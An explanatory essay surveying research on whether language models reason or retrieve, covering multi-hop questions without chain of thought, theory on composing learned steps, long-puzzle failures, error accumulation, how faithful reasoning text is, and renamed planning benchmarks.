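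In January 2023 the AI researcher Leo Gao suggested that language models would keep struggling to combine facts without a chain of thought. He proposed testing this by asking for the sum of uranium's atomic number and the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both answered correctly in all 128 attempts. This question is easier than it looks because the model can look up the two numbers in parallel. Gao's harder question was which element has an atomic number equal to Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. Gemini 3 Pro got it right 80% of the time with filler, and Opus 4.5 never got it right.

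The next big improvement came with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In September 2026 Subramani wrote 24 new prompts and compared Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, with reasoning switched off. Astra did at least as well as Sol on every prompt. One group of prompts asked for the same element in increasingly roundabout ways. In the shortest, the model had to identify the inventor who gave Belgrade's airport its name, count the letters in his surname and name the element with that atomic number. Longer versions replaced Belgrade with a description, and then replaced parts of that description with further descriptions.

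| How the question identifies the city | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade, by name | 100% | 30% |
| The national capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube described as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

It is very unlikely that any training text connected all these facts. Astra could have skipped some of the links, since few airports bear an inventor's name. But if it had skipped all the geography, adding more geography wouldn't have lowered its score. The lowest score may be no better than guessing, because most surnames have between four and nine letters, which leaves only six likely elements. The scores of 62% and 70% are well above that. Subramani roughly estimates that Astra can manage four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, compared with two or three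 for Sol. The test was informal, with 20 to 50 attempts per question.

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a model can join facts only if some text has already joined them. They better fit the reasoning account, or the milder view that models retrieve facts and combine them over a limited number of steps. The falling scores don't settle which of the two is right, because a model that applies a general procedure but sometimes fails to recall a fact would also do worse with each added link.

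OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) confirms that Astra can do far more than earlier models without a chain of thought. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* roughly estimates that, without written steps, Astra probably succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person 15 to 40 minutes. Yet Subramani thinks that a person who knew the relevant facts would need less than two minutes to answer any of the questions about chains of facts that Astra got wrong. Following a chain of facts thus seems unusually hard for a model that can't write anything down.

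Looping might explain part of Astra's improvement, but there is little public evidence for this. Shortly before Astra's release, *The Information* reported that the model is a looped transformer. Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future* that only part of the model is looped, and that OpenAI researchers responded that they had limited their use of the technique. In early September, Raschka thought *The Information*'s report was probably right but found no official confirmation.

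*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Raschka notes that this could equally describe a model with twice as many ordinary layers.

Subramani suspects that looping matters even at this modest depth, because each pass gives the model another chance to retrieve facts stored in its early layers. Zhang and colleagues found this mechanism in their eight-layer model. But Zhang and Chen's looped model failed at the same kind of task, so looping alone wouldn't guarantee the improvement, and Astra also differs from Sol in its training. Separating the effects of looping and training would require training large models that differ only in the loop and testing them on questions like these.

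## Can chaining familiar steps reach conclusions found in no training text?

Imagine a diagram with ten layers of three points, in which every point is linked to all three points in the next layer. It has 81 links, nine between each layer and the next, but 3^10 = 59,049 paths from the first layer to the last. Someone who has memorized the 81 links can produce any of these paths, including ones nobody has traced before. Sixty random paths, about 0.1% of the total, will nearly always include every link.

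If each link in the drawing is a step of inference and each path is an argument, a model could retrieve every step and still reach a conclusion that appears in no training text. By writing each step down, it could also avoid the trouble models have with two-hop questions. But the drawing leaves out mistakes and doesn't show how to pick a path that leads to a useful conclusion.

### Why writing out the steps helps

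Most texts discuss closely related things. An encyclopedia article about France names the capital and an article about Paris describes its climate, but the article about France seldom mentions the climate of Paris. In *Why think step by step?*, Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023) argue that written steps are useful because training text is local in this way. A model asked about the climate of France's capital does better if it first writes "the capital of France is Paris", since its training text often contains each fact but rarely both together.

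The same idea applies to probabilities. Suppose A and C rarely appear in the same text, but each often appears with B. If A is related to C only through B, then

P(C given A) = sum over all values of B of P(C given B) × P(B given A)

A model can learn from local text how neighbouring variables are related, then estimate how two distant variables are related by working through the ones between them. Prystawski and colleagues proved that, for an idealised learner that sees only neighbouring pairs in a chain of variables, this indirect estimate is always closer to the truth than a direct one. The learner's direct estimate for two distant variables treats all values as equally likely.

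The researchers then trained small transformers on artificial worlds of 100 variables, each either 0 or 1. Each training sample showed only a few variables that were close together in the network of influences, and certain strongly related pairs never appeared in the same sample. The models estimated the probabilities for these pairs much better when they could first write down other variables. They did about as well choosing those variables themselves as when the researchers supplied the ideal ones. Irrelevant variables didn't help, and neither did writing steps when the training samples had shown nearly all the variables at once.

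The models in this experiment learned only how strongly the value of one variable goes with that of another, so each link in the chain is an association. Chaining these associations still gave good answers to questions that no training sample covered. The answers were estimates rather than deductions, but they show that a chain of associations can be informative when each link reflects a real dependence.

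### Storing links instead of paths

Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari generalized this kind of argument in *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (October 2026). Suppose only the latest c tokens affect what may come next. We can then draw a de Bruijn graph, which has a point for every sequence of c tokens and a link wherever writing one more token turns one sequence into another. If the only tokens are 0 and 1 and c is 4, writing a 1 after 0110 leads to 1101, because the oldest token drops out. A chain of thought is a path through this graph. For each task, Nadgir and colleagues keep only links that lie on a path from a permitted start to an answer, and they remove any links that would let a path loop.

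A rule that predicts the next token from the latest c tokens is an n-gram model with n = c + 1, so the theorems apply to the kind of system Kambhampati starts from when he describes language models.

A path counts as covered if each of its links appears somewhere in the training paths. If E is the number of links and the training paths are a random sample, the average number of samples needed to cover all but a fraction ε of the paths is at most

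E / ε

The proof relies on the fact that the links that take longest to appear in the samples also lie on the fewest paths. A link on a fraction p of all paths takes about 1/p samples to appear, but its absence leaves only that fraction of paths uncovered. For the ten layers of points, the theorem guarantees 95% coverage after at most 81/0.05 = 1,620 samples on average, and the true number is far smaller.

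The second theorem compares the number of links with the number of paths, P. If V is the number of different tokens, some de Bruijn graphs satisfy

E ≤ V^c (V + 1) / 2

P ≥ C(V − 2m, 0)^c + C(V − 2m, 1)^c + … + C(V − 2m, V − 2m)^c

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and m is a whole number that limits the number of starts and answers in the graph. With V = 20, c = 2 and m = 2, there are at most 4,200 links but more than 601 million paths.

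According to the third theorem, paths of at most 2c + 1 links are enough to cover every link in such a graph, although its longest path has at least c(V − 2m + 1) links. In the same example, these bounds are 5 and 34. Short paths are enough because c new tokens replace the whole context, so no point is far from a start or an answer.

These theorems concern what the training paths contain, and a transformer might still fail to learn it. The number of links is also small only compared with the number of paths. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a context of two tokens, the bound on E is about 60 trillion, several times the number of tokens in a large pretraining set. However, any one task uses only a tiny part of this graph.

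Nadgir and colleagues trained transformers with about 0.8 million parameters on paths from graphs of different sizes. The number of samples the models needed grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of links in the graph, at seven or eight samples per link. In some cases a model learned more than 95% of the paths after training on as few as one in 100 billion of them. Models trained only on short paths also assigned substantial probability to much longer ones.

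The standard was lenient, though. A path counted as learned if the model gave it at least a tenth of the probability it would have if all paths were equally likely. A separate measure allowed the model to put up to 5% of its probability on invalid tokens. At that rate, only about one in six 34-step paths would have no invalid tokens.

Another experiment tested whether the models had found the simplest description of the paths. The researchers encrypted the tokens with a substitution cipher that changed every 4, 8 or 16 tokens. All the paths used the same series of ciphers, so a model that had learned the underlying structure would have needed no more samples than before. But the number of samples needed rose with the number of links in the encrypted text. These small transformers had evidently learned literal transitions from one run of tokens to the next. This fits the middle reading of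 the retrieval account, on which models combine retrieved steps but mostly lack general procedures.

### Keeping the current state in view

In most real problems, the next step depends on more than the last few words, unless the solver keeps writing down the current state of the problem. Someone solving −4(2x + 13) + 10 = −122 who writes only "subtract 10 from both sides, divide both sides by −4" has to work out the current equation from everything so far. If they write out the new equation after each operation, they need only the latest one.

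Nadgir and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters on 50,000 solved equations written in several styles. It solved 97.3% of new equations when it wrote out the current equation after every operation. When it listed only the operations, it solved 58.7%, hardly better than the 56.4% it solved when it answered directly. A test with stories about who had moved which object suggests that the benefit doesn't come from extra text alone. Models that kept restating what each character believed scored 86.6%, while models that wrote nearly as much but noted only the latest change scored 43.8%.

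The researchers also replaced an equation in the model's working with one from a different problem. A model trained to write every equation usually went on to solve the new one, as deduction requires when a premise changes. But relying on the written equations made it vulnerable to disruption. In another test, the researchers sometimes inserted a random operation, such as dividing both sides by 5. This didn't change the solution, but the model had to work around it. When each step had a 20% chance of an insertion, the model solved 333 of 1,000 equations. The model that listed only operations solved 473, though the operations it listed often didn't lead to its answer.

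Writing every equation also kept accuracy fairly stable as problems grew longer, but only up to 12 operations, the longest in the training set. Longer problems probably contain equations unlike any the model had practised on, so some steps were unfamiliar. This may be why the model did less well on them than the third theorem might lead one to hope.

Nadgir and colleagues tested whether larger models also depend mainly on recent text. They restricted Qwen3 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters to the prompt and the latest part of their own chain of thought. The smaller model kept 75% of its usual accuracy with 70 tokens of recent text on school maths problems, 400 on harder maths and 900 on graduate-level science. Its correct chains of thought on these tasks averaged roughly 1,000, 4,000 and 6,000 tokens or more. When it saw the same number of tokens picked at random from its earlier text,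 it kept only 0%, 2% and 27% of its usual accuracy.

So most of what these models need for the next step is usually nearby. Even with the restriction, they can still use some information from older text, because the hidden states of recent tokens can carry it forward. The prompt also remains visible throughout, whereas in the theorems all relevant information must fit in the latest c tokens.

### Steps that do not recombine

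Earlier experiments found that models often can't recombine steps they seem to know. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) broke problems such as long multiplication into graphs that link each intermediate result to the results it depends on. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications. The model did almost perfectly on new problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones, even when the training examples showed every step of the working.

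Dziri and colleagues then searched the training data for fragments of each solution, where a fragment was an intermediate result together with all the steps leading to it. Fragments of correctly solved problems appeared significantly more often in the training data than fragments of problems the model got wrong. The researchers concluded that the models match pieces of familiar solutions and don't learn a general method. In one test of multiplying four-digit by two-digit numbers, 82.3% of the correct answers had at least one mistake in the working.

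A model that had stored single steps and could combine them freely wouldn't need to have seen such large fragments. But the evidence is only a correlation, and common fragments may belong to easier problems. GPT-3 and GPT-4 are also old models, so these scores don't show what current models can do.

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, found a sharper failure with an artificial task. Their models had to apply two operations to short strings of letters. One replaced each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, and the other moved the first letter to the end, so that APPLE became PPLEA. There are four ways to apply two operations in a row if either can be repeated. Models trained on the replacement twice and on both mixed orders got every problem of these kinds right, but they got only 0.01% right when they had to apply the move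 twice. Their intermediate steps were correct, but their final answers were wrong.

The models had not learned "move the first letter to the end" as a step that works on any string at any point. But training on only three combinations did little to favor learning it that way. Each link in Nadgir's graphs appeared in many different paths, which probably made it easier to learn separately from the rest of the path. Zhao and colleagues also found that the models quickly learned the missing combination when it made up only about 0.015% of the further training data.

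Zhao and colleagues explain their results with a theorem. Roughly, the expected error on a test is at most the error in training plus 2BΔ, where B is the largest possible error on one problem and Δ measures, from 0 to 1, how much the test differs from the training data. This is an upper limit, so it doesn't imply that models must fail on unfamiliar problems. If Δ is 1, the theorem only guarantees that the error won't exceed about twice its maximum, which is true of any model.

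The letter task also allowed a shortcut, because the two operations give the same result in either order. Models trained on one order and tested on the other always gave the right answer, but wrote the steps in the wrong order. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (November 2026) finds that such equivalences encourage shortcuts in models that work step by step. Accuracy was near zero on new combinations that weren't equivalent to any in training. The shortcuts disappeared when the researchers used a task in which no two combinations were equivalent. So whether a model learns reusable steps depends partly on whether it can solve its training problems without them.

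### What happened in the long puzzles

Apple's puzzle experiments are the best-known evidence that reasoning models fail when a chain of steps grows long. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so solutions quickly become very long as disks are added, even though the method stays the same. Farajtabar and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always succeeded with five disks, which take 31 moves, but began to fail with eight, which take 255. Giving models the algorithm in the prompt hardly helped.

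In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply that credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, Lawsen (2025) objected that the largest puzzles required more text than the models could produce. At about 10 tokens per move, a 64,000-token output limit leaves room for only 12 or 13 disks. The test also included a puzzle about taking pairs of people across a river under certain restrictions, which has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three. The models got no credit for the unsolvable versions, whatever they answered.

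Both objections were fair, and Farajtabar and colleagues removed towers of more than 12 disks and river puzzles with six or more pairs from the paper. But the main result still held, because models also failed on much smaller puzzles. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came after about 40 of the 255 moves, long before a model could reach its output limit. In the river puzzle, models failed with three pairs, which need only 11 crossings.

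Lawsen also asked several models for a program that would solve the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, and almost all the answers were correct. This shows that the models could express the method, but such programs are common in textbooks and on the web, so a model could have recalled one. The test was small, as Lawsen admits, and it didn't require the models to carry out the method.

In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) had a model make one move at a time in a Tower of Hanoi program that showed it the position after every move. Its performance still collapsed, and no later than before. So losing track of the disks can't fully explain the failures.

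The models in these studies are out of date. Bubeck claims that newer models are free of the problem, but the Quanta Magazine essay gives no figures from a new test to support this. Recent models have certainly improved on long tasks in general, but results from the first half of 2026 still show some effect of length. *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (2026), published in May, uses abstract problems about which items are equivalent, with no familiar content to help. Models without reasoning training had trouble when the links formed a complicated network. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 made far fewer errors, and the length of the chain was their main limit.

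### How small errors add up

A solver that knows every step can still fail at long chains. If it gets each step wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, and never corrects a mistake, the probability that all n steps are correct is (1 − ε)^n. At a 1% error rate, that probability is 37% for 100 steps and 0.004% for 1,000. Lawsen applies the same formula to single tokens. In a text of 10,000 tokens, 99.99% accuracy per token gives a success rate of just under 37%, and 99.9% gives less than 0.005%.

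Dziri and colleagues allow for some recovery. If sₙ is the probability of being right after n steps, and c now stands for the chance that a solver that has gone wrong gets back on track at the next step, then

sₙ = (1 − ε − c)sₙ₋₁ + c

In a long chain, sₙ approaches c/(c + ε). Dziri and colleagues assume that c is much smaller than ε because they treat recovery as luck, such as a second mistake that happens to cancel the first. On that assumption, a long chain is almost sure to go wrong.

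But a model can complete long chains more reliably if it checks its work. If it catches nine out of ten wrong steps before moving on and retries them, its error rate per step falls from 1% to about 0.1%, so it can manage chains about ten times as long. If it instead notices mistakes only later, but has a 9% chance at each step of going back and repairing them, its accuracy levels off at 90%, however long the chain.

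| With a 1% error rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| Catches nine in ten errors at once | 99% | 90% | 36% |
| Repairs errors later, 9% chance per step | 93% | 90% | 90% |

Reasoning models often write many thousands of tokens and still get hard problems right. They must either make errors extremely rarely or correct many of them, so the simple formula is a poor guide to how far such models can get. But the calculations assume that errors are independent, and a model that repeats the same mistake on every attempt gains nothing by trying again. Farajtabar and colleagues found that, on the hardest puzzles, models often settled on an early wrong solution and used the rest of their tokens on it.

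The error rate can also change with the problem. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks, but went wrong before the 50th with twelve. With a fixed error rate per move, a longer solution wouldn't make the first mistake come sooner. The model may have used different methods for the two towers, or applied the same method less reliably to the larger one. Tal Linzen, a researcher at NYU and Google whose group has reported results similar to Apple's, told Quanta Magazine that a system should "apply an algorithm reliably", whether or not anyone calls that reasoning.

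### Which valid step to take

A solver that makes only valid moves still has to choose among them, as a theorem prover does. Suppose only one of the three links from each point in the ten-layer drawing leads towards the proof someone wants. From a given starting point there are 3^9 = 19,683 valid paths, only one of which is the proof, and storing all 81 links doesn't help the solver find it.

Nadgir and colleagues leave this problem out of their theorems by removing every link that doesn't lie on a path to an answer. Their training samples are also complete paths, with no dead ends. They do point out the related difficulty that a larger vocabulary gives the model more valid tokens to choose from at each step. Prystawski and colleagues likewise expect the choice to become much harder when a model can take abstract steps as well as fill in the values of particular variables.

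The need to choose between moves may also partly explain why models could make 100 moves in the Tower of Hanoi but failed after about four crossings in the river-crossing puzzle. Lawsen points out that the standard algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi fixes every move, so someone who knows it doesn't have to search. Without such an algorithm, a solver has to look ahead and reject moves that lead to a dead end. Farajtabar and colleagues suggest instead that the models failed because they had seldom seen larger river puzzles, which are rare on the web. Both explanations could be true, since familiarity with a puzzle is one way to know which move to make.

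Good guesses at each step make a proof much easier to find. A solver that picks the useful link 90% of the time will find the nine-step proof in 39% of attempts, and needs two or three attempts on average. Over 100 steps, the same solver would succeed only about once in 38,000 attempts, unless it can recognise a dead end and go back. A solver can make such guesses from a new problem's resemblance to old ones, but the new problem may need a step that was useless in all of them.

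## Does the text a model writes before answering carry its reasoning?

Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens before they answer. Kambhampati compares this to mumbling to jog one's memory. He told Quanta Magazine that the words barely matter as long as they lead to something useful, although related words may help. He doubts that a model would accurately describe its steps before giving a solution, because "that's a much harder task than just guessing the solution".

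If this mumbling hypothesis is correct, models should often give right answers after wrong steps, and altering a step should often leave the answer unchanged. Training on irrelevant steps should also sometimes work as well as training on correct ones.

Researchers have confirmed all three to some extent, but what the results mean depends on which of these claims they are testing:

- The text describes the computation. The written steps are the ones by which the network reached its answer.
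- The text is part of the computation. The network uses what the text says, so different content could lead to a different answer.
- The text merely buys more computation. Each extra token gives the network another pass through its layers, and any token would do.

Wang (2026) draws a similar distinction in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* and points out that most experiments change several of these things at once. If a model writes that Russ's spouse is Hay and then uses the word "Hay" to look up the birthplace, the text is part of the computation. If the model's answer, "Showing", was already determined before it wrote anything, the same sentence might be an accurate description that played no part in the answer. If a row of dots would have helped just as much, the sentence only gave the model more computation before it answered.

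Kambhampati denies that the text a model writes before answering reliably describes its computation. He can still accept that the text is part of the computation, since even a retrieval cue has to affect the computation to work. He and his opponents disagree about whether the text contains results that the next step needs or only cues that make a good answer easier to retrieve.

### Right answers after wrong steps

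Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) used mazes in *Beyond Semantics*, a study from Kambhampati's group, because it is hard to mark ordinary English as valid or invalid. They trained transformers with about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each on a 30-by-30 grid. Every training example contained a maze, a record of how a standard search algorithm called A* had explored it, and a path to the goal. A* follows fixed rules, so a program can check every line of the records the models write.

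The models sometimes found a valid path after writing an invalid record. This was rare for a model trained and tested on mazes without loops, since 97.7% of its valid paths followed a valid record. The share was 81.1% for a model trained on mazes with randomly placed walls. In a separate test on problems longer than those in training, the share fell to about half. The standard is strict because one wrong line invalidates a record that may be thousands of tokens long.

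The researchers then gave each training maze the search record of a different maze. On mazes without loops, a model trained on paths alone solved 10% of new problems, one trained with correct records solved 79.9%, and one trained with swapped records solved 83.3%. On mazes with random walls, the model trained with correct records solved 56.2% and the one trained with swapped records solved 89.1%. As the researchers increased the proportion of swapped records, accuracy fell and then recovered, so consistency seems to have mattered more than correctness.

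Reinforcement learning didn't make the records more reliable either. It raised the random-wall model's accuracy from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its valid paths that came after a valid record fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The reward depended only on the path, not on whether the record was correct.

These small models solved one kind of problem, but Valmeekam and colleagues report largely consistent results from fine-tuning Qwen3 8B, an ordinary pretrained model. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experiment on question answering, in which Llama and Qwen models fine-tuned on incorrect intermediate steps and correct answers did better than those fine-tuned on correct steps.

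This is strong evidence that text can be useful without describing the computation, but much weaker evidence that the models retrieved their answers. A path remembered from another maze would soon run into a wall, so a model that solves 89.1% of new mazes must be working out most of the path from the maze it is given. It may do some of this work while writing the irrelevant record and some while writing the path, since each move it writes becomes input for the next. During training, the model may also have learned from the swapped records how cells on a grid connect.

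### Dots in place of words

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, replaced the written steps with dots to test whether a network can use extra tokens that have no meaning. They trained a four-layer transformer with 34 million parameters on 10 million artificial problems. Each problem listed several groups of digits, and the model had to decide whether any three groups added up to zero in every position, counting only the last digit of each sum. With 12 groups of three digits, models that answered immediately scored 66%, which is close to guessing, while models that first produced a row of dots scored 100%.

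Dots suit this problem because the network can do most of the computation in parallel. At each dot it can add one pair of groups, and the next layer can check whether a third group completes the sum. But the models had to learn this from a mix of examples with dots and examples with the sums for all the pairs written out. Models trained on dots alone stayed at about 71% on a slightly longer version of the task. Training on written steps that depended on earlier steps didn't help models use dots either.

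Dots can't replace every chain of thought, because a dot is the same whatever the network has just computed. When the model writes a result such as "Hay", that word returns to the first layer as new input, so later calculations can build on it. Dots let the network do more calculations in parallel, but the number of layers still limits how many it can do in sequence.

GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 gained nothing from filler on common tests, but some later models benefit from it without special training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026) tested DeepSeek V3 (671 billion parameters) and Kimi K2 (a trillion). On one task, a short series of equations in which each value depended on the one before, filler raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi's from 18% to 36%.

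The researchers then looked at the hidden states above the filler and, across four kinds of task, recovered the unwritten intermediate values 82–94% of the time. When DeepSeek failed to add two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, it had usually found both numbers but not their sum. Patching showed that the network used its computations above the filler. In the equation task, replacing the stored attention keys and values at the dots with those from another problem changed the answer 34.7% of the time, and in 6.4% of cases the model gave the other problem's answer.

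So text can help just by giving a model more computation. The dots are weak evidence for the mumbling hypothesis, though people sometimes cite them in its support, because a dot contains little that could prompt recall. With the extra computation, these models worked out intermediate results and combined them, which matches the reasoning account.

### Text that does jog the memory

The best evidence for mumbling comes from simple factual questions. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni et al., 2026) tested 2,000 of them on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, which can all answer with or without reasoning. Most questions needed only one fact, so there was little to deduce, but all three models still did better with reasoning on.

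To find out why, the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think", repeated until it was equally long.

| Gemini 2.5 Flash, one attempt per question | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| "Let me think", repeated | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| Its own reasoning | 27.9% | 56.9% |

Meaningless text thus gave most of the benefit on a single attempt. But the researchers were more interested in whether the model could find the answer at least once in up to 100 attempts, and on that measure its own reasoning was clearly better than meaningless text. They extracted the facts mentioned in the reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest as a list. The list recovered most of the remaining benefit, and it helped even with reasoning switched off. For example, the model gave the wrong name for the tenth king of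 Nepal when it answered directly, but the right one after a list of the first nine.

Gekhman and colleagues call this factual priming and compare it to the way one idea helps people recall related ones. This is association in the classic sense, and close to what Kambhampati describes. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), the Google and Technion study, supports the comparison with memory. Longer thinking recovered many facts that models had stored but couldn't recall, and at most 20% of the facts they hadn't stored.

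What the model wrote did matter, though. On EntityQuestions, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered correctly 71.1% of the time when all the facts it had mentioned were true, but only 32.2% of the time when at least one was false. Part of that gap arises because hard questions lead to both more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained between attempts at the same question.

These results also concern questions that anyone would answer from memory. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) points out that the best text to write before answering such questions is whatever helps the model recall the fact, which need not be a deduction. Reasoning models recalled more facts when told to think step by step, an instruction they don't need for mathematics or programming. If their mathematical steps mainly served to aid recall, one would expect them to be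 good at recalling plain facts without the instruction too.

### Changing one step at a time

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the raw text their reasoning models write, so researchers mostly test open models. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, tested eleven of them, from 1.5 billion to 1.1 trillion parameters, mainly on mathematics. They slightly changed the numbers in one step, asked the model to answer straight away, and measured how much the probability of its original answer moved. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with those steps altered too. If the two changes in probability are N and S, the step's score is

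(|N| + |S|) / 2

They call a step decorative if it scores 0.005 or less, meaning that altering it moved the probability by an average of at most half a percentage point. On a standard set of maths problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B.

Nemotron3-Super-120B kept most of its accuracy when the researchers removed the lowest-scoring half of its steps, but its accuracy dropped quickly when they removed the highest-scoring ones. The mumbling hypothesis explains the first result better than the second, because if the words barely mattered, it shouldn't make much difference which steps the researchers removed.

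A low score doesn't prove that a step was useless, either. Someone who does a sum twice could delete either calculation and still get the right answer. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) finds that changing a single step rarely matters, and explains this by the same kind of redundancy. Altering the earlier steps as well, as Zhao and colleagues did, only partly solves the problem.

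They ask for the answer immediately, so their test can also miss a step that matters because of what the model writes afterwards. A decision to try a different method, for example, may not change the answer until several steps later. *Thought Anchors* (2025) allows for this by having the model write the rest of the text again, and found that sentences that made a plan or expressed uncertainty influenced the outcome more than sentences that calculated something or recalled a fact. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) adds that editing a model's text by hand has smaller and less stable effects on its decisions than selecting a version the model wrote itself.

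Other tests show directly that models can use what they have written as intermediate results in a computation. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on artificial tasks and then changed an intermediate value in its text. The later steps changed to match, and often so did the answer. The equation-solving model that Nadgir and colleagues trained behaved the same way when they replaced one equation with another.

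How much of a model's reasoning the text carries also seems to depend on the question's difficulty. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) read the hidden states of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B while the models wrote. On easy recall questions, the final answer was often readable in the hidden states long before it appeared in the text, so much of the text was not needed to reach it. Stopping early saved up to 80% of the tokens at similar accuracy. On graduate-level science questions it saved only 30%, because the models reached their answers much later. The models wrote that they had made a mistake almost only in responses where the hidden states showed a large change in the expected answer. At least some of the text therefore reflects the network's internal computation.

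### What models cannot do without writing

If the steps a model writes before answering contributed little to its answers, it would do nearly as well without them. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff estimate that GPT-5.5, without written steps, succeeds half the time on questions that take a person about three minutes. This time horizon has doubled every 373 days since 2019, though the figure could be anywhere from 167 to 691 days. The horizon for software tasks with written steps has doubled every 182 days. At those rates, the ratio of the horizon with written steps to the one without would double about once a year, but the comparison is rough because the tasks differ.

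GPT-6 Astra may have narrowed the gap, since even the low end of its estimated range, 15 minutes, is far above the trend, which would reach only about seven minutes by 2028. But without written steps, models are still far from able to do tasks that take a person many hours.

The gap shows that writing before answering helps a great deal, but it doesn't show whether the content helps or only the extra computation. Suppose someone shuffles a row of cups hundreds of times and asks where each cup ended up. Each swap applies to the result of the one before. Under a widely held assumption in complexity theory, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't solve such problems for every number of swaps by producing filler dots, however many, but it can if it writes down the positions as it goes. So for problems like this, the text has to carry intermediate results.

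Kambhampati could reply that each written result is a cue that helps the model retrieve the next step. That may be true, but such a cue is not much like mumbling, because its exact words matter, just as a wrong carried digit in a long addition gives a wrong sum.

### Why an unfaithful trace does not show retrieval

A text is faithful to the extent that it matches the model's computation, whereas the retrieval account is about what kind of computation that is. A model can reason and still describe its reasoning badly. DeepSeek V3 solved equations in several steps while processing a row of dots, which described none of those steps. People also often explain poorly how they reached a conclusion, and we don't infer that they must have remembered it.

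Even a faithful text wouldn't settle whether a model reasoned or retrieved. If a model recited a memorised proof, the text would accurately show the order in which the network produced the steps, but the model wouldn't have deduced the conclusion.

Kambhampati and colleagues are more cautious about this than the word "mumbling" suggests. They object to users treating the text as evidence of what happens inside the model, and say that it can have an interpretable meaning but doesn't need one. They also propose that the text works as a learned addition to the prompt, perhaps by making a new problem look more like those in training, but they call this speculative. Their experiments support the objection much better than they support the proposal.

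## What happens when a familiar problem is reworded or altered?

Recalling a solution requires a match with something remembered, such as the wording, the setting or the numbers, while working it out requires only the starting facts, the rules and the goal. Experimenters can therefore change the features a model might have memorized, keep those needed to work out the answer, and see whether the model still succeeds. They can also keep the problem looking familiar but change a detail that matters, so that the remembered answer is now wrong.

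If models only reassemble familiar text, they should fail both tests. If they apply general steps, they should mostly pass, though perhaps with more effort.

### One problem in two vocabularies

Planning problems suit the first test because a program can rename everything in them and then check the answers. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) contains about 26,000 planning prompts, many of them with the names obfuscated. In the obfuscated Blocksworld problems, picking up a block becomes "attacking" an object, and a block that sits on another becomes an object that "craves" another. Here is the earlier problem about the yellow, orange, red and blue blocks in both vocabularies.

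| | Ordinary names | Obfuscated names |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Red is on blue, and yellow is on orange. Blue and orange are on the table. Red and yellow are clear. The hand is empty. | Object a craves object b, and object d craves object c. Planet b, planet c. Province a, province d. Harmony. |
| Goal | Orange is on red. | Object c craves object a. |
| Plan | Unstack yellow from orange. Put down yellow. Pick up orange. Stack orange on red. | Feast d from c. Succumb d. Attack c. Overcome c from a. |

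The obfuscated prompt also gives the rules. For example, you can attack an object only if "province" and "planet" are true of it and there is "harmony". A solver can follow these rules without realising that "harmony" means an empty hand.

Ordinary planning programs treat names only as labels. Drew McDermott introduced renamed problems to the International Planning Competition in 1998 to catch programs that relied on knowledge of particular domains.

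### Planning scores since 2023

Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4 on 600 Blocksworld problems. It solved 210 with the ordinary names, one with the names in the table, and none with random strings of letters and digits. With a worked example added to the prompt, it still solved only 26 with the names in the table and 12 with the random strings.

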